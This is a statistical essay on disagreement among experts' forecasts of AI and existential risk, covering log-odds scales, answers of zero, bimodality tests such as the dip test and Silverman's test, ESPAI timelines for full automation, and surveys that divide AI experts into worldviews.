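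Percentage points are the natural unit for decisions that depend on expected harm. In a world of 8 billion people, a 40% chance of extinction means 3.2 billion expected deaths and a 1% chance means 80 million. The second panel's estimates differ by far fewer expected deaths than that. But the log scale better shows whether experts understand the problem the same way. Three members of the first panel agree completely, while no two members of the second give similar answers, except perhaps those at 1% and 3%.

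Averages also depend on the scale. Grilo compared several ways of averaging the nonzero answers on AI extinction, including the ordinary mean, the median and the geometric mean, which is the average taken on a logarithmic scale. The highest result was about 22 times the lowest, which is a big difference for a policymaker but much smaller than the differences between individual forecasters.

### Answers of exactly zero

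Zero has no logarithm, so anyone who works on a log scale has to decide how to treat answers of 0%. In the XPT, seven of the 163 answers on AI extinction were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Some of these forecasters may have meant that the event is impossible. Grilo calls such answers nonsensical, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low number.

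If a fifth expert joined the second panel above and answered 0%, the standard deviation would stay at 1.2 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation would depend on how the analyst handled the 0%, which has no finite log-odds.

| Treatment of the zero | Standard deviation of log-odds | Interquartile range of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Replace it with 1 in 10 million | 2.2 | 4.0 |
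| Replace it with 1 in a quadrillion | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Trim the lowest and highest answers | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Dropping answers of zero is simple, and Grilo did so throughout. But this removes the most sceptical people, so the remaining answers are too high on average and usually too close together. In the XPT, it would also affect the superforecasters more than the experts.

Replacing the zero keeps the person in the sample, but the analyst has to make up the replacement value. As the table shows, the choice of value can more than double the standard deviation. titotal plotted the zeros as one in a quadrillion so they would appear on the charts, but left them out of the standard deviations and warned that this might make the standard deviations too low.

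Trimming removes the same number of answers from each end, so it treats the most and least worried experts alike and needs no made-up values. But it discards real answers, which is a serious loss in a small panel, and it may remove the disagreement the analyst wanted to measure.

Quartiles and medians avoid most of this problem because they depend on the order of the answers, and a zero ranks lowest whatever number replaces it. The interquartile range is therefore 4.0 with either replacement. This works as long as fewer than a quarter of the panel answer zero. It is sensible to keep the zeros in the ranking, report the quartiles and state how many zeros there were. A geometric mean is the worst choice here, because a single true zero makes the whole panel's average zero.

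### One in a million or one in a trillion

On the log scale, one in a million is six units from one in a trillion and about as far from 50%. This probably does not reflect what people believe, because few have any feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion. The first is about the chance of 20 heads in a row with a fair coin, and the second is about the chance of 40.

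There is good evidence that people handle very small probabilities badly. Morris notes that people often treat a tiny probability as zero, but overestimate it when asked to think about it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes how errors close to zero are lopsided, because there is much more room to answer too high than too low. Wording also has a huge effect. In one survey, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events.

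Common sense is little help in catching mistakes in probability estimates. titotal points out that someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is larger than a microstate's and smaller than those of the world's biggest countries, so even a bad guess is off by a limited amount. A probability has no such lower limit. Experience doesn't help either, because a forecaster would need to make millions of one-in-a-million forecasts before anyone could tell whether they were accurate.

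The other argument against taking these gaps seriously is that they make little practical difference. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion will both worry about other things first. The XPT offers some indirect evidence that people can act alike despite assigning different probabilities. When the organizers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

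But this argument fails for anyone who weighs expected deaths. In a population of 8 billion, a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-trillion risk means 0.008. If a government values each life at $10 million, it should be willing to spend up to $80 billion to remove the larger risk but only $80,000 to remove the smaller one. Morris reports that some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower figure as though it were the higher one.

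Those who think the gaps are real point to the reasoning behind the numbers. XPT forecasters who gave low estimates often stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, including people on small islands and uncontacted tribes. Those who gave higher estimates often made arguments about engineered pathogens or AI in control of critical systems. Someone who thinks an AI would have to overcome several independent obstacles will multiply several small probabilities and may sincerely arrive at one in a trillion, but someone who thinks one breakthrough would defeat all the obstacles together will not. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI from a popular podcast, likewise found that the two sides differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts, and less in their moral views.

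There is also evidence that precise numbers contain information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of political events by 1,832 people to a few broad categories, such as the seven verbal grades that US intelligence agencies use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The study shows that forecasters can usefully distinguish 60% from 70%, but it has little bearing on numbers far below 1% because the finest scale it compared was whole percentages.

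Experts who share a model of the world and agree on every step of the argument could also differ by factors of a hundred because they filled in the numbers carelessly. When someone multiplies several uncertain factors, the logarithms of the errors add. If an estimate has four factors, each with an independent error of about one order of magnitude, the standard deviation of the result is the square root of four, or about two orders of magnitude. That is titotal's estimate of the typical spread within a group.

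titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, treats the whole spread as error of this kind. In a simulation, an evaluator estimates 100 possible threats and picks out the one with the highest estimate. That threat tends to be one that the evaluator has badly overestimated, and the median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. titotal stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It also applies to a lone evaluator. If the errors of 88 forecasters were truly independent, most of them would cancel out, and the group's median would usually be within a factor of two or so of the truth. The errors that survive are the ones that everybody shares, and the spread of answers reveals nothing about those.

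Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may really disagree with other participants about how fragile humanity is, or some people may just write smaller numbers than others whenever an event seems unlikely.

The dispute matters less for the XPT than the range of eleven orders of magnitude suggests. About 5% of the nonzero answers were below one in a million. Together with the seven zeros, they came from roughly 15 of the 163 people. If one raises all these answers to one in a million, on the grounds that nobody can distinguish smaller numbers, the range shrinks to six orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining disagreement is between numbers that people can understand and would act on, such as 0.01%, 1% and 30%.

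Experiments could settle part of the question. Morris proposes testing whether forecasters contradict themselves when judging very rare events, asking them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as death by lightning, and having them forecast in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. If a forecaster passed these tests, researchers should take their one-in-a-trillion estimate literally.

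### Four months of discussion

Morris reports that on the questions where participants had disagreed most, including extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the prizes for persuasion. The organizers had expected discussion to reduce the spread, as it should have if the spread came mostly from carelessness or missing information.

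The format may be partly to blame. People argued in written comment threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. Participants complained afterwards that the 59 questions left too little time for the central points of dispute, and that some teammates made little effort. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A later project brought smaller groups of concerned and sceptical forecasters together for closer discussion.

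Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. If skill at reciprocal scoring indicates good judgment, this favors the sceptics. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; they were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may just show that they know their colleagues.

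### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

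Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. The experts were less wrong, but four related questions are a small basis for judging either group.

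The institute then compared forecasters' near-term accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to trust forecasters who estimate a risk of 0.01% more than those who estimate 10%.

This is partly because people who fear extinction and people who dismiss it gave the same forecasts on many of the short-range questions, such as those for 2024, so the outcomes favor neither side. The next batch of questions is due in 2030, and experts and superforecasters differ sharply on at least one of them. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

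Superforecasters and AI experts would probably still have much of their disagreement even if they agreed on how fast AI will progress. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the roughly two dozen AI experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption.

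## The date of full automation: testing whether expert opinion has two peaks

The XPT's estimates of extinction form a long tail, with no obvious place to divide the experts into two sides. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzes ESPAI's 2023 data on timing and finds a different pattern for full automation. For certain years, one large cluster of experts puts the probability of full automation near 0% and another puts it near 100%, a split Adamczewski describes as "extremely polarised".

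### Clusters at both ends

"Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. To combine the two halves, the survey's analysts turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve that gives the probability of full automation by any given year. Adamczewski picked a year and drew a histogram of each person's probability for it.

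The histograms for 2040 and 2060 are very skewed, with a large majority of experts giving very low probabilities and a tail of others giving high ones. The histograms for 2080 and 2100 have big clusters near 0% and near 100%. Most experts think full automation is nearly certain by 2500, but a tail of sceptics remains. ESPAI also asked when machines will be able to do all *tasks*, a wording that produces much earlier dates. Those histograms also shift from low to high probabilities for later years, but Adamczewski saw no strong second peak in any year.

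Adamczewski judged the shapes by eye and reported no formal test. Nobody appears to have published one since, although AI Impacts notes in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that anyone can analyze the data with the new open-source code.

Counting peaks by eye is risky because a histogram's shape depends on the width of its bars. In *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016) describe a well-known example, the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. An early researcher drew a histogram with wide bars and concluded that the printers had used two kinds of paper. Later researchers ran a formal test and settled on seven groups, while Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found four with their own test.

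Another weakness of the ESPAI histograms is that nobody was asked about 2080 or 2100. The latest year in the occupation question was 2073, 50 years ahead. The median answer for that year was 10%, and about 85% of the answers were 60% or lower, so the half of the sample that gave probabilities had no big cluster near 100%. If the histograms pool both halves, as the survey's overall forecasts do, the high cluster in 2080 must come mainly from the people who answered in years, or from the curves fitted to the answers.

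The fitted curves can be more extreme than the answers they are based on. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the curve that earlier analysts fitted to this person's answers gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimates that their method fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly. Such errors could move people from the middle of the histogram to its ends.

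### The bimodality coefficient

The simplest measure of bimodality needs only the skewness and the kurtosis:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Kurtosis here is calculated without subtracting 3. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, so it scores 1/3. A uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally common, has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, so it scores 5/9, or about 0.556. Analysts take any score above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks.

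Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, trace the coefficient to a 1990 software manual, which listed it under "Miscellaneous Formulas". For a sample of n people, the manual corrects the skewness and kurtosis for sample size and uses

BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n−1)² / ((n−2)(n−3)))

where excess kurtosis is the version with 3 subtracted.

The squared skewness accounts for camps of unequal size. A split of 79 to 21 has almost the same kurtosis as a bell curve, so kurtosis alone can't distinguish them. With squared skewness included, the uncorrected formula gives exactly 1 for any distribution with just two distinct answers, however unequal the split. According to RDocumentation's *bimodality_coefficient*, no other distribution can reach this maximum.

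The drawback is that skewness raises the score even when there is only one peak. The exponential distribution is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9, so it scores (4 + 1)/9, exactly 5/9. It belongs to a larger family, the gamma distributions, whose shape depends on a parameter a. Their skewness squared is 4/a and their kurtosis is 3 + 6/a, so the coefficient is

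BC = (a + 4) / (3a + 6)

The exponential distribution is the case a = 1. With a = 0.5, the distribution is more skewed and scores 4.5/7.5 = 0.60, which is above the threshold. But *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012), a set of MIT course notes, shows that every gamma distribution with shape a ≤ 1 has a single peak, at zero.

Pfister and colleagues made a similar example with 100 invented values. A skewed distribution with one obvious peak scored above the threshold, and higher than a very similar distribution with two peaks. They add that nobody can derive how the coefficient varies by chance, so it can't provide a proper significance test.

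Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, measured how often such false alarms happen. They simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 values from a single population and raised the values to a power between 1 and 5 to distort the distribution. The coefficient wrongly indicated two peaks in 21% of these samples, though a table in the same paper gives 14%. Squaring values from a standard bell curve produces exactly the gamma shape with a = 0.5. A fifth of the samples were squared, so they may account for most of the false alarms.

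### The dip test

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) instead uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of experts at or below each possible answer. If the distribution has one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes the curve steepen again after flattening in the gap between the peaks.

The test works as follows:

1. Draw the cumulative curve of the actual answers.
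2. Among all curves that steepen once and then flatten once, find the one that stays closest to it.
3. Measure the largest vertical distance between the two curves. This is the dip.
4. Draw many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these dips that are at least as large as the real one.

Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because it is the one-peaked distribution hardest to tell apart from a two-peaked one in large samples. A sample with a clear single peak will usually have a smaller dip than a uniform one, so the test is cautious. It gave no false alarms in Freeman and Dale's simulations.

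The dip is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the experts give one answer and half give another. In a sample of n people who don't all agree, it is at least 1/(2n). The dip and the coefficient respond differently to a small minority, as the three imaginary ten-person panels show.

| | Two camps | Lone dissenter | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimodality coefficient, corrected for sample size | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
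| Dip | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

By the coefficient, the panel with one dissenter is more bimodal than the evenly split panel. The dip is as large as possible for the even split and as small as possible for the other two. Neither measure depends on how far apart the camps are in percentage points. If five experts said 10% and five said 11%, both scores would be the same as if the second five had said 30%.

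### Smoothing away the second peak

Bernard Silverman proposed another test in 1981. It begins by replacing each answer with a small bell curve and adding these curves together to form one smooth curve. The width of the small curves is called the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth leaves many peaks. Widening it merges them and, because the small curves are bell curves, never adds a new one.

The critical bandwidth is the smallest bandwidth that leaves a single peak, so a large value means the data need a lot of smoothing before the second peak disappears. Two equal groups of identical answers merge into one peak when the bandwidth is half the distance between them. In the two-camp panel, whose members say 10% or 30%, the critical bandwidth is therefore 10 points.

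To judge whether the critical bandwidth is surprisingly large, the analyst draws many new samples from the smoothed, one-peaked line, rescales them to the original variance, and finds the critical bandwidth of each. The p-value is the share of new samples that need at least as much smoothing as the real data. The same procedure can test for more than two peaks by starting from a two-peaked line, or for more than three by starting from a three-peaked line.

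Silverman later worked out some of the method's mathematical properties in *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, but other statisticians found a flaw in the last step. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues explain that the new samples don't correctly reproduce how the critical bandwidth varies by chance. When they simulated populations with one peak, a test at the 5% level should have given a false alarm about one time in twenty, but Silverman's hardly ever did. A test that so rarely finds a second peak will also miss many real ones. Answers far from the rest can also affect the result, because each forms its own small bump.

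### One bell curve or two

A fourth method tests whether two bell curves describe the answers better than one. A single bell curve is described by two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation, while a mixture of two takes five: two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in the first group. The mixture always fits at least as well because it is more flexible, so the analyst has to penalize it for the three extra numbers.

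Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is the most common choice. It equals twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the model. The model with the lower AIC is preferred, so the mixture has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 3. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each parameter more as the sample size grows. *Quantifying Bimodality Part 2* (Frankland and Zumbo, 2023) instead develops a significance test based on the ratio of the two models' likelihoods.

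All of these compare the number of *components*, which may differ from the number of peaks. Two bell curves of equal size and standard deviation add up to a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A skewed distribution with one peak is also often easier to describe with two bell curves, a tall one for the main group and a wide one for the tail. In Freeman and Dale's simulations, AIC chose two components for 81% of the samples from a single population. Four fifths of those samples had been distorted so that they were no longer bell-shaped, so 81% is roughly the result we would expect if AIC chose two components for every distorted sample.

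The method is very sensitive, however, when the data do come from two bell curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, simulated 600 values from two equal groups 2.5 standard deviations apart, a population with two peaks. Silverman's test did not detect the two peaks (p = 0.25), but AIC and BIC both selected two components in the paper's simulations of the same population.

### Small panels and round numbers

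Most expert panels are far smaller than that. *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* (Maechler), the documentation for a widely used version of the dip test, gives an example with two groups of 50 people whose means are three standard deviations apart. The test usually finds nothing significant, even though the population has two peaks.

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues measured this more systematically by drawing 500 samples from each of several populations with two peaks. In one, half the values form a fairly narrow peak around 0.2 and half form a broad one around 0.75. In another, 95% of values lie around 0.3 and the other 5% are close to 0.97, much like a survey in which a few experts are almost certain of disaster. The table gives the share of samples in which each test detected a second peak at the 5% significance level.

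| Population and test | 50 people | 100 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, dip test | 12% | 35% | 49% |
| Two equal groups, Silverman's test | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Small second group, dip test | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Small second group, Silverman's test | 0% | 0.4% | 37% |

The dip test was unlikely to detect the small group, because the dip depends on how many people are in the group. Freeman and Dale found the same effect of group size in samples of 2,000. Two equal groups had to be about three standard deviations apart for the test to detect them, but a group with 5% of the people had to be about seven standard deviations from the rest.

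A corrected version of Silverman's test, which counts peaks only within a known range, did much better. It detected the small second group in 86% of the samples of 50. Probabilities have a known range, from 0% to 100%. However, this version assumes that a one-peaked distribution peaks inside the range rather than at either end, and experts' answers often pile up at exactly 0% or 100%.

In large surveys, the main problem is instead false alarms caused by experts giving round numbers. The tests assume that answers can fall anywhere on the scale and that few are identical. The MIT notes prove that the dip is at least half the share of the second most common answer. If 20% of experts say 0% and 15% say 5%, the dip is at least 0.075, whatever the other experts say.

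As the sample grows, the dips of the random uniform samples shrink, but this minimum stays the same. With n people, no more than about 5% of the uniform samples have a dip above 1.36/√n. This is because the dip can't be larger than the greatest distance between the sample's cumulative curve and the uniform distribution's straight line, and 1.36/√n is the standard 5% limit for that distance. For 1,000 people the limit is 0.043, so the dip test is certain to report more than one peak if the second most common answer has a share of 8.6% or more.

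Round numbers also affect the other methods. Silverman's test compares the real data, which has heaps at 5% and 10%, with samples from a smooth curve that has none. Fitting a mixture of bell curves fails unless the software rules out very narrow curves, because the likelihood grows without limit as a curve narrows around a heap of identical answers. The result may then depend on how narrow a curve the software allows. The bimodality coefficient hardly changes, since rounding has little effect on skewness or kurtosis.

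An analyst can reduce the problem by replacing each answer with a random number from the range it might represent, such as 3% to 7% for an answer of 5%, and repeating the test many times. But nobody knows how wide these ranges should be. If someone who says 50% means anything from 30% to 70%, a lack of answers between 30% and 50% is not evidence of a gap in opinion.

### False alarms about catastrophe

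Estimates of catastrophe are skewed and rounded, so they are likely to produce these false alarms. The invented panel of twenty experts modeled on ESPAI's general extinction question has a skewness of 1.7 and a kurtosis of 4.7. Its coefficient is 0.84, or 0.73 after correcting for sample size, both well above 5/9.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers in that panel. A beta distribution is a standard smooth curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The one with the same mean and standard deviation as the real answers (16.2% and 23 points) falls steadily from 0% to 100%. It has only one peak, but its coefficient is 0.76. A coefficient around 0.75 for ESPAI's answers would therefore show only that the answers are skewed.

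The dip test would probably also report a false second peak, because respondents round their answers. ESPAI's general question had 1,321 answers, and with that many, the test is certain to report a second peak if the second most common answer has a share of at least 7.5%. That share is 15% in the invented panel, and it is probably large enough in the real data too, given how many people choose 1%, 5% or 10%.

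Small panels have the reverse problem. Even if the XPT's 29 AI specialists were divided into two camps, the dip test would probably miss the split unless the camps were similar in size and very far apart.

### How one group can produce two peaks

The forecasts of full automation cluster near 0% and 100%. A single group of experts can produce both clusters if their opinions about the date vary widely and each expert is fairly confident, so the clusters don't require two camps. Skew or rounding alone probably doesn't explain them, since a curve that falls steadily from one end has no cluster at the other.

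Suppose the experts' median dates follow a bell curve around a central year c, with a standard deviation of t years. Each expert is unsure about the date, and their own forecast is a bell curve around their median date m, with a standard deviation of s years. So t measures disagreement between experts and s measures the uncertainty of each one. An expert's probability that automation arrives by the central year is

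p = Φ((c − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An expert whose median date is exactly c says 50%. One whose median date is two standard deviations later (m = c + 2s) says about 2%.

Since the median dates vary around c with standard deviation t, the quantity (c − m)/s is t/s times a standard bell-curve variable. The share of experts who give a probability of x or less is therefore Φ(z·s/t), where z is the point on the standard bell curve with Φ(z) = x. The slope of this cumulative curve is the height of the histogram at x:

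height = (s/t) × exp(½ z² (1 − s²/t²))

The value of z² is zero at a probability of 50% and grows as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The shape of the histogram therefore depends only on whether the term in the inner brackets is negative, zero or positive. If t is smaller than s, the term is negative and the histogram has a single hump at 50%. If t equals s, the term is zero and the histogram is flat, with every probability equally common. If t is larger than s, the term is positive and the histogram is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 50% and a peak at each end.

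| Disagreement divided by uncertainty (t/s) | Experts below 10% | Between 10% and 90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The U shape appears because turning dates into probabilities squeezes a broad range of dates into two small regions of the probability scale. If the experts are confident, everyone whose date is well before the central year says nearly 100%, whether that date is 30 years earlier or 80, and everyone whose date is well after it says nearly 0%.

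The same calculation works for other years. Suppose the central year is 2090, the experts' median dates have a standard deviation of 60 years, and each expert's uncertainty is 30 years.

| Year | Experts below 10% | Between 10% and 90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2060 | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 2090 | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| 2140 | 7% | 35% | 58% |

This is much like what Adamczewski found for occupations, even though every expert in the example belongs to the same bell curve. Most experts give low probabilities for the early years and high probabilities for the later ones. For years in the middle, their answers cluster at both ends of the probability scale.

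### Why occupations and tasks look different

The survey's raw answers allow a rough check of this explanation. The people who answered in years gave the dates required for the model. Their answers are so skewed that it is better to use the logarithm of the number of years from 2023. The derivation still holds, because it works on any time scale where the two bell curves describe the answers reasonably well.

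Disagreement is the spread in the dates by which different experts give full automation a 50% chance. If those dates follow a bell curve, their 15th and 85th percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart. Uncertainty is estimated from the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance, which are 2.56 standard deviations apart for someone whose forecast is a bell curve.

| | All occupations | All tasks |
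|---|---|---|
| Years until 50% likely, 15th and 85th percentiles of experts | 20 and 200 | 7 and 50 |
| Years until 10% and 90% likely, median answers | 40 and 100 | 5 and 50 |
| Disagreement (t), in natural logarithms | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty (s), in natural logarithms | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| t/s | 3.1 | 1.1 |

With the ratio of 3.1 for occupations, about a third of experts should give less than a 10% chance of full automation by the central year, and another third should give more than 90%. The median answer was 70 years, so the central year is 2093, which falls between the two years for which Adamczewski saw two clusters. With the ratio of 1.1 for tasks, the histogram should be almost flat, which fits the lack of a strong second peak. Experts disagreed somewhat more about occupations than about tasks, but the larger difference was in their confidence, which was typically much higher for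 occupations.

These ratios are approximate. The median answers for 10% and 90% may come from different people, so they may not describe any one expert's uncertainty. Using the 15th or 85th percentiles of those answers instead of the medians lowers the ratio to between 1.8 and 2.3 for occupations and raises it to between 1.2 and 1.5 for tasks. The U shape would then be weaker for occupations and slightly visible for tasks, but the clusters would still be more obvious for occupations. The calculation also leaves out the half of the sample who gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers were lower.

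### Telling two camps from one wide group

A formal test would not settle whether the experts form camps, because a U-shaped histogram has two peaks whether or not they do. When disagreement is twice as large as uncertainty, the dip is about 0.09, roughly twice the limit of 0.043 for a survey of 1,000 people. The dip test would almost certainly detect more than one peak, and correctly so. This would show that, for that year, extreme probabilities are more common than middling ones, which is useful to know because it means that an average near 50% describes few of the experts.

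Changing the scale is one way to check for an actual gap. If nobody gave an answer between 20% and 80%, that range would be empty on any scale. On the log-odds scale, the U-shaped histogram for the central year becomes a single hump around 50%, because 0.1% and 0.001% are no longer squeezed together. In the model with t/s = 2, nearly half the experts are between 10% and 90%.

A better check is to look at the dates themselves. If one camp expected full automation around 2050 and another expected it after 2200, few median dates would fall in between. Among those who answered in years about occupations, the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile were 20, 70 and 200 years. Each is about three times the one before, which fits a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Three percentiles can't rule out a gap between them, but the full set of answers is public. *Multimode* (2018) describes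 a package for R, a programming language for statistics, that can run several of these tests on the answers. The analyst would have to deal with the popular round answers, such as 50 and 100 years.

Real camps can also exist without producing two peaks. If half the experts have a median date of 2050 and the other half 2080, and each expert is unsure by about 60 years, the first group would give a 60% chance of full automation by 2065 and the second 40%. A little variation within each group would merge their answers into a single peak, even if the groups had entirely different reasons for their dates.

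The evidence on full automation suggests one group of confident experts whose dates vary widely rather than two camps, although it is too indirect to rule out a split. More histograms of the same question are unlikely to help much. If there are camps, their members should also give similar answers to other questions about AI.

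## "Controllable tool" or "uncontrollable agent": deciding whether AI experts fall into camps

Severin Field asked AI experts about several beliefs in one survey, so the results can show whether people who agree on one question also agree on others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that they do, and that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI as either a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent". The survey found that certain beliefs go together, but a population with no camps would produce the same pattern.

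### What the survey measured

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using a language model to pick out the main objections to AI safety.

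The main evidence for the two worldviews is a network diagram. Each point is a statement, and a line joins two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. With 111 people, any correlation above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so the significance requirement has no effect. The diagram shows only the statements with the strongest correlations. Three make up the "tool" view: future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, catastrophic risks are overstated, and people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Two make up the "agent" view: advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

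The clusters in the diagram are therefore clusters of statements. Field did not sort the respondents into groups or test whether two groups describe them better than one or five.

A correlation of 0.25 also leaves room for many mixed opinions. If half the experts agreed with each of two statements, this correlation would mean that 62.5% either agreed with both or disagreed with both, compared with 50% by chance. Mixed opinions are common in Field's survey, where 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, although the first belongs to the tool view and the second to the agent view. Holding both opinions is reasonable, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

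### One scale of concern or two camps

A simple simulation shows why correlations between statements can't reveal camps. It creates imaginary experts who differ only in how concerned they are, with no gap anywhere on the scale:

1. Draw each expert's level of concern from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each of the five statements, draw another number from the same bell curve, to represent everything else that affects the answer. Add it to the expert's concern and divide by √2, which keeps the standard deviation at 1.
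3. Turn the result into an answer from 1 to 5, with cuts at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Reverse the answers to the three "tool" statements, since concerned experts disagree with them.

In a large population created this way, any two statements of the same worldview correlate at 0.46, and any two of opposite worldviews at −0.46. A network diagram would show a cluster of tool beliefs and a cluster of agent beliefs.

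If only the first step changes, so that half the experts have a concern of exactly −1 and the other half exactly +1, the population really has two camps. The correlations are then 0.47 and −0.47, which are too close in size to 0.46 to distinguish with a survey of 111 people.

Answers to a single statement don't distinguish the two populations either. The most common answer in both is the neutral 3, given by 38% of experts in the first and 34% in the second. The difference appears only when we average each person's five answers, scored so that 5 always means the most concern. The table shows every second possible average from 1.8 to 4.2.

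| Average answer | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale of concern | 3% | 6% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Two camps | 4% | 11% | 8% | 3% | 8% | 11% | 4% |

Averaging works because the other influences on each answer partly cancel out, while the expert's concern does not. On one statement, the two camps are about two standard deviations apart, too close to form separate peaks. On the average of five, they are more than four standard deviations apart. This greater separation is the main advantage of asking several questions, and it requires a score for each person. A histogram of respondents' average scores would have been better evidence for or against two worldviews than the network diagram.

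### Sorting people into groups

The simplest method that sorts people into groups is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the software places k centers among the respondents, often at random. It assigns each person to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes group. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between people and their centers.

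k-means always finds as many groups as the analyst asks for. If we apply it to a single bell curve with k = 2, it cuts the curve in the middle, and the two halves account for 64% of the variance. That sounds like an impressive result, but there were no groups to find. Oxford University Press' *AI attitudes and behaviour* describes a cluster analysis of over 2,000 researchers that divided what it calls a "spectrum of attitudes" into eight groups, from "Challengers" to "Pioneers". Such groups can be a convenient summary without being camps.

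The groups also depend on what goes into the analysis. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) used k-means to divide 961 students into four clusters, but warns that the clusters are not stable psychological types and could change with different features or settings. One survey item counted twice because it was included both on its own and as part of an index.

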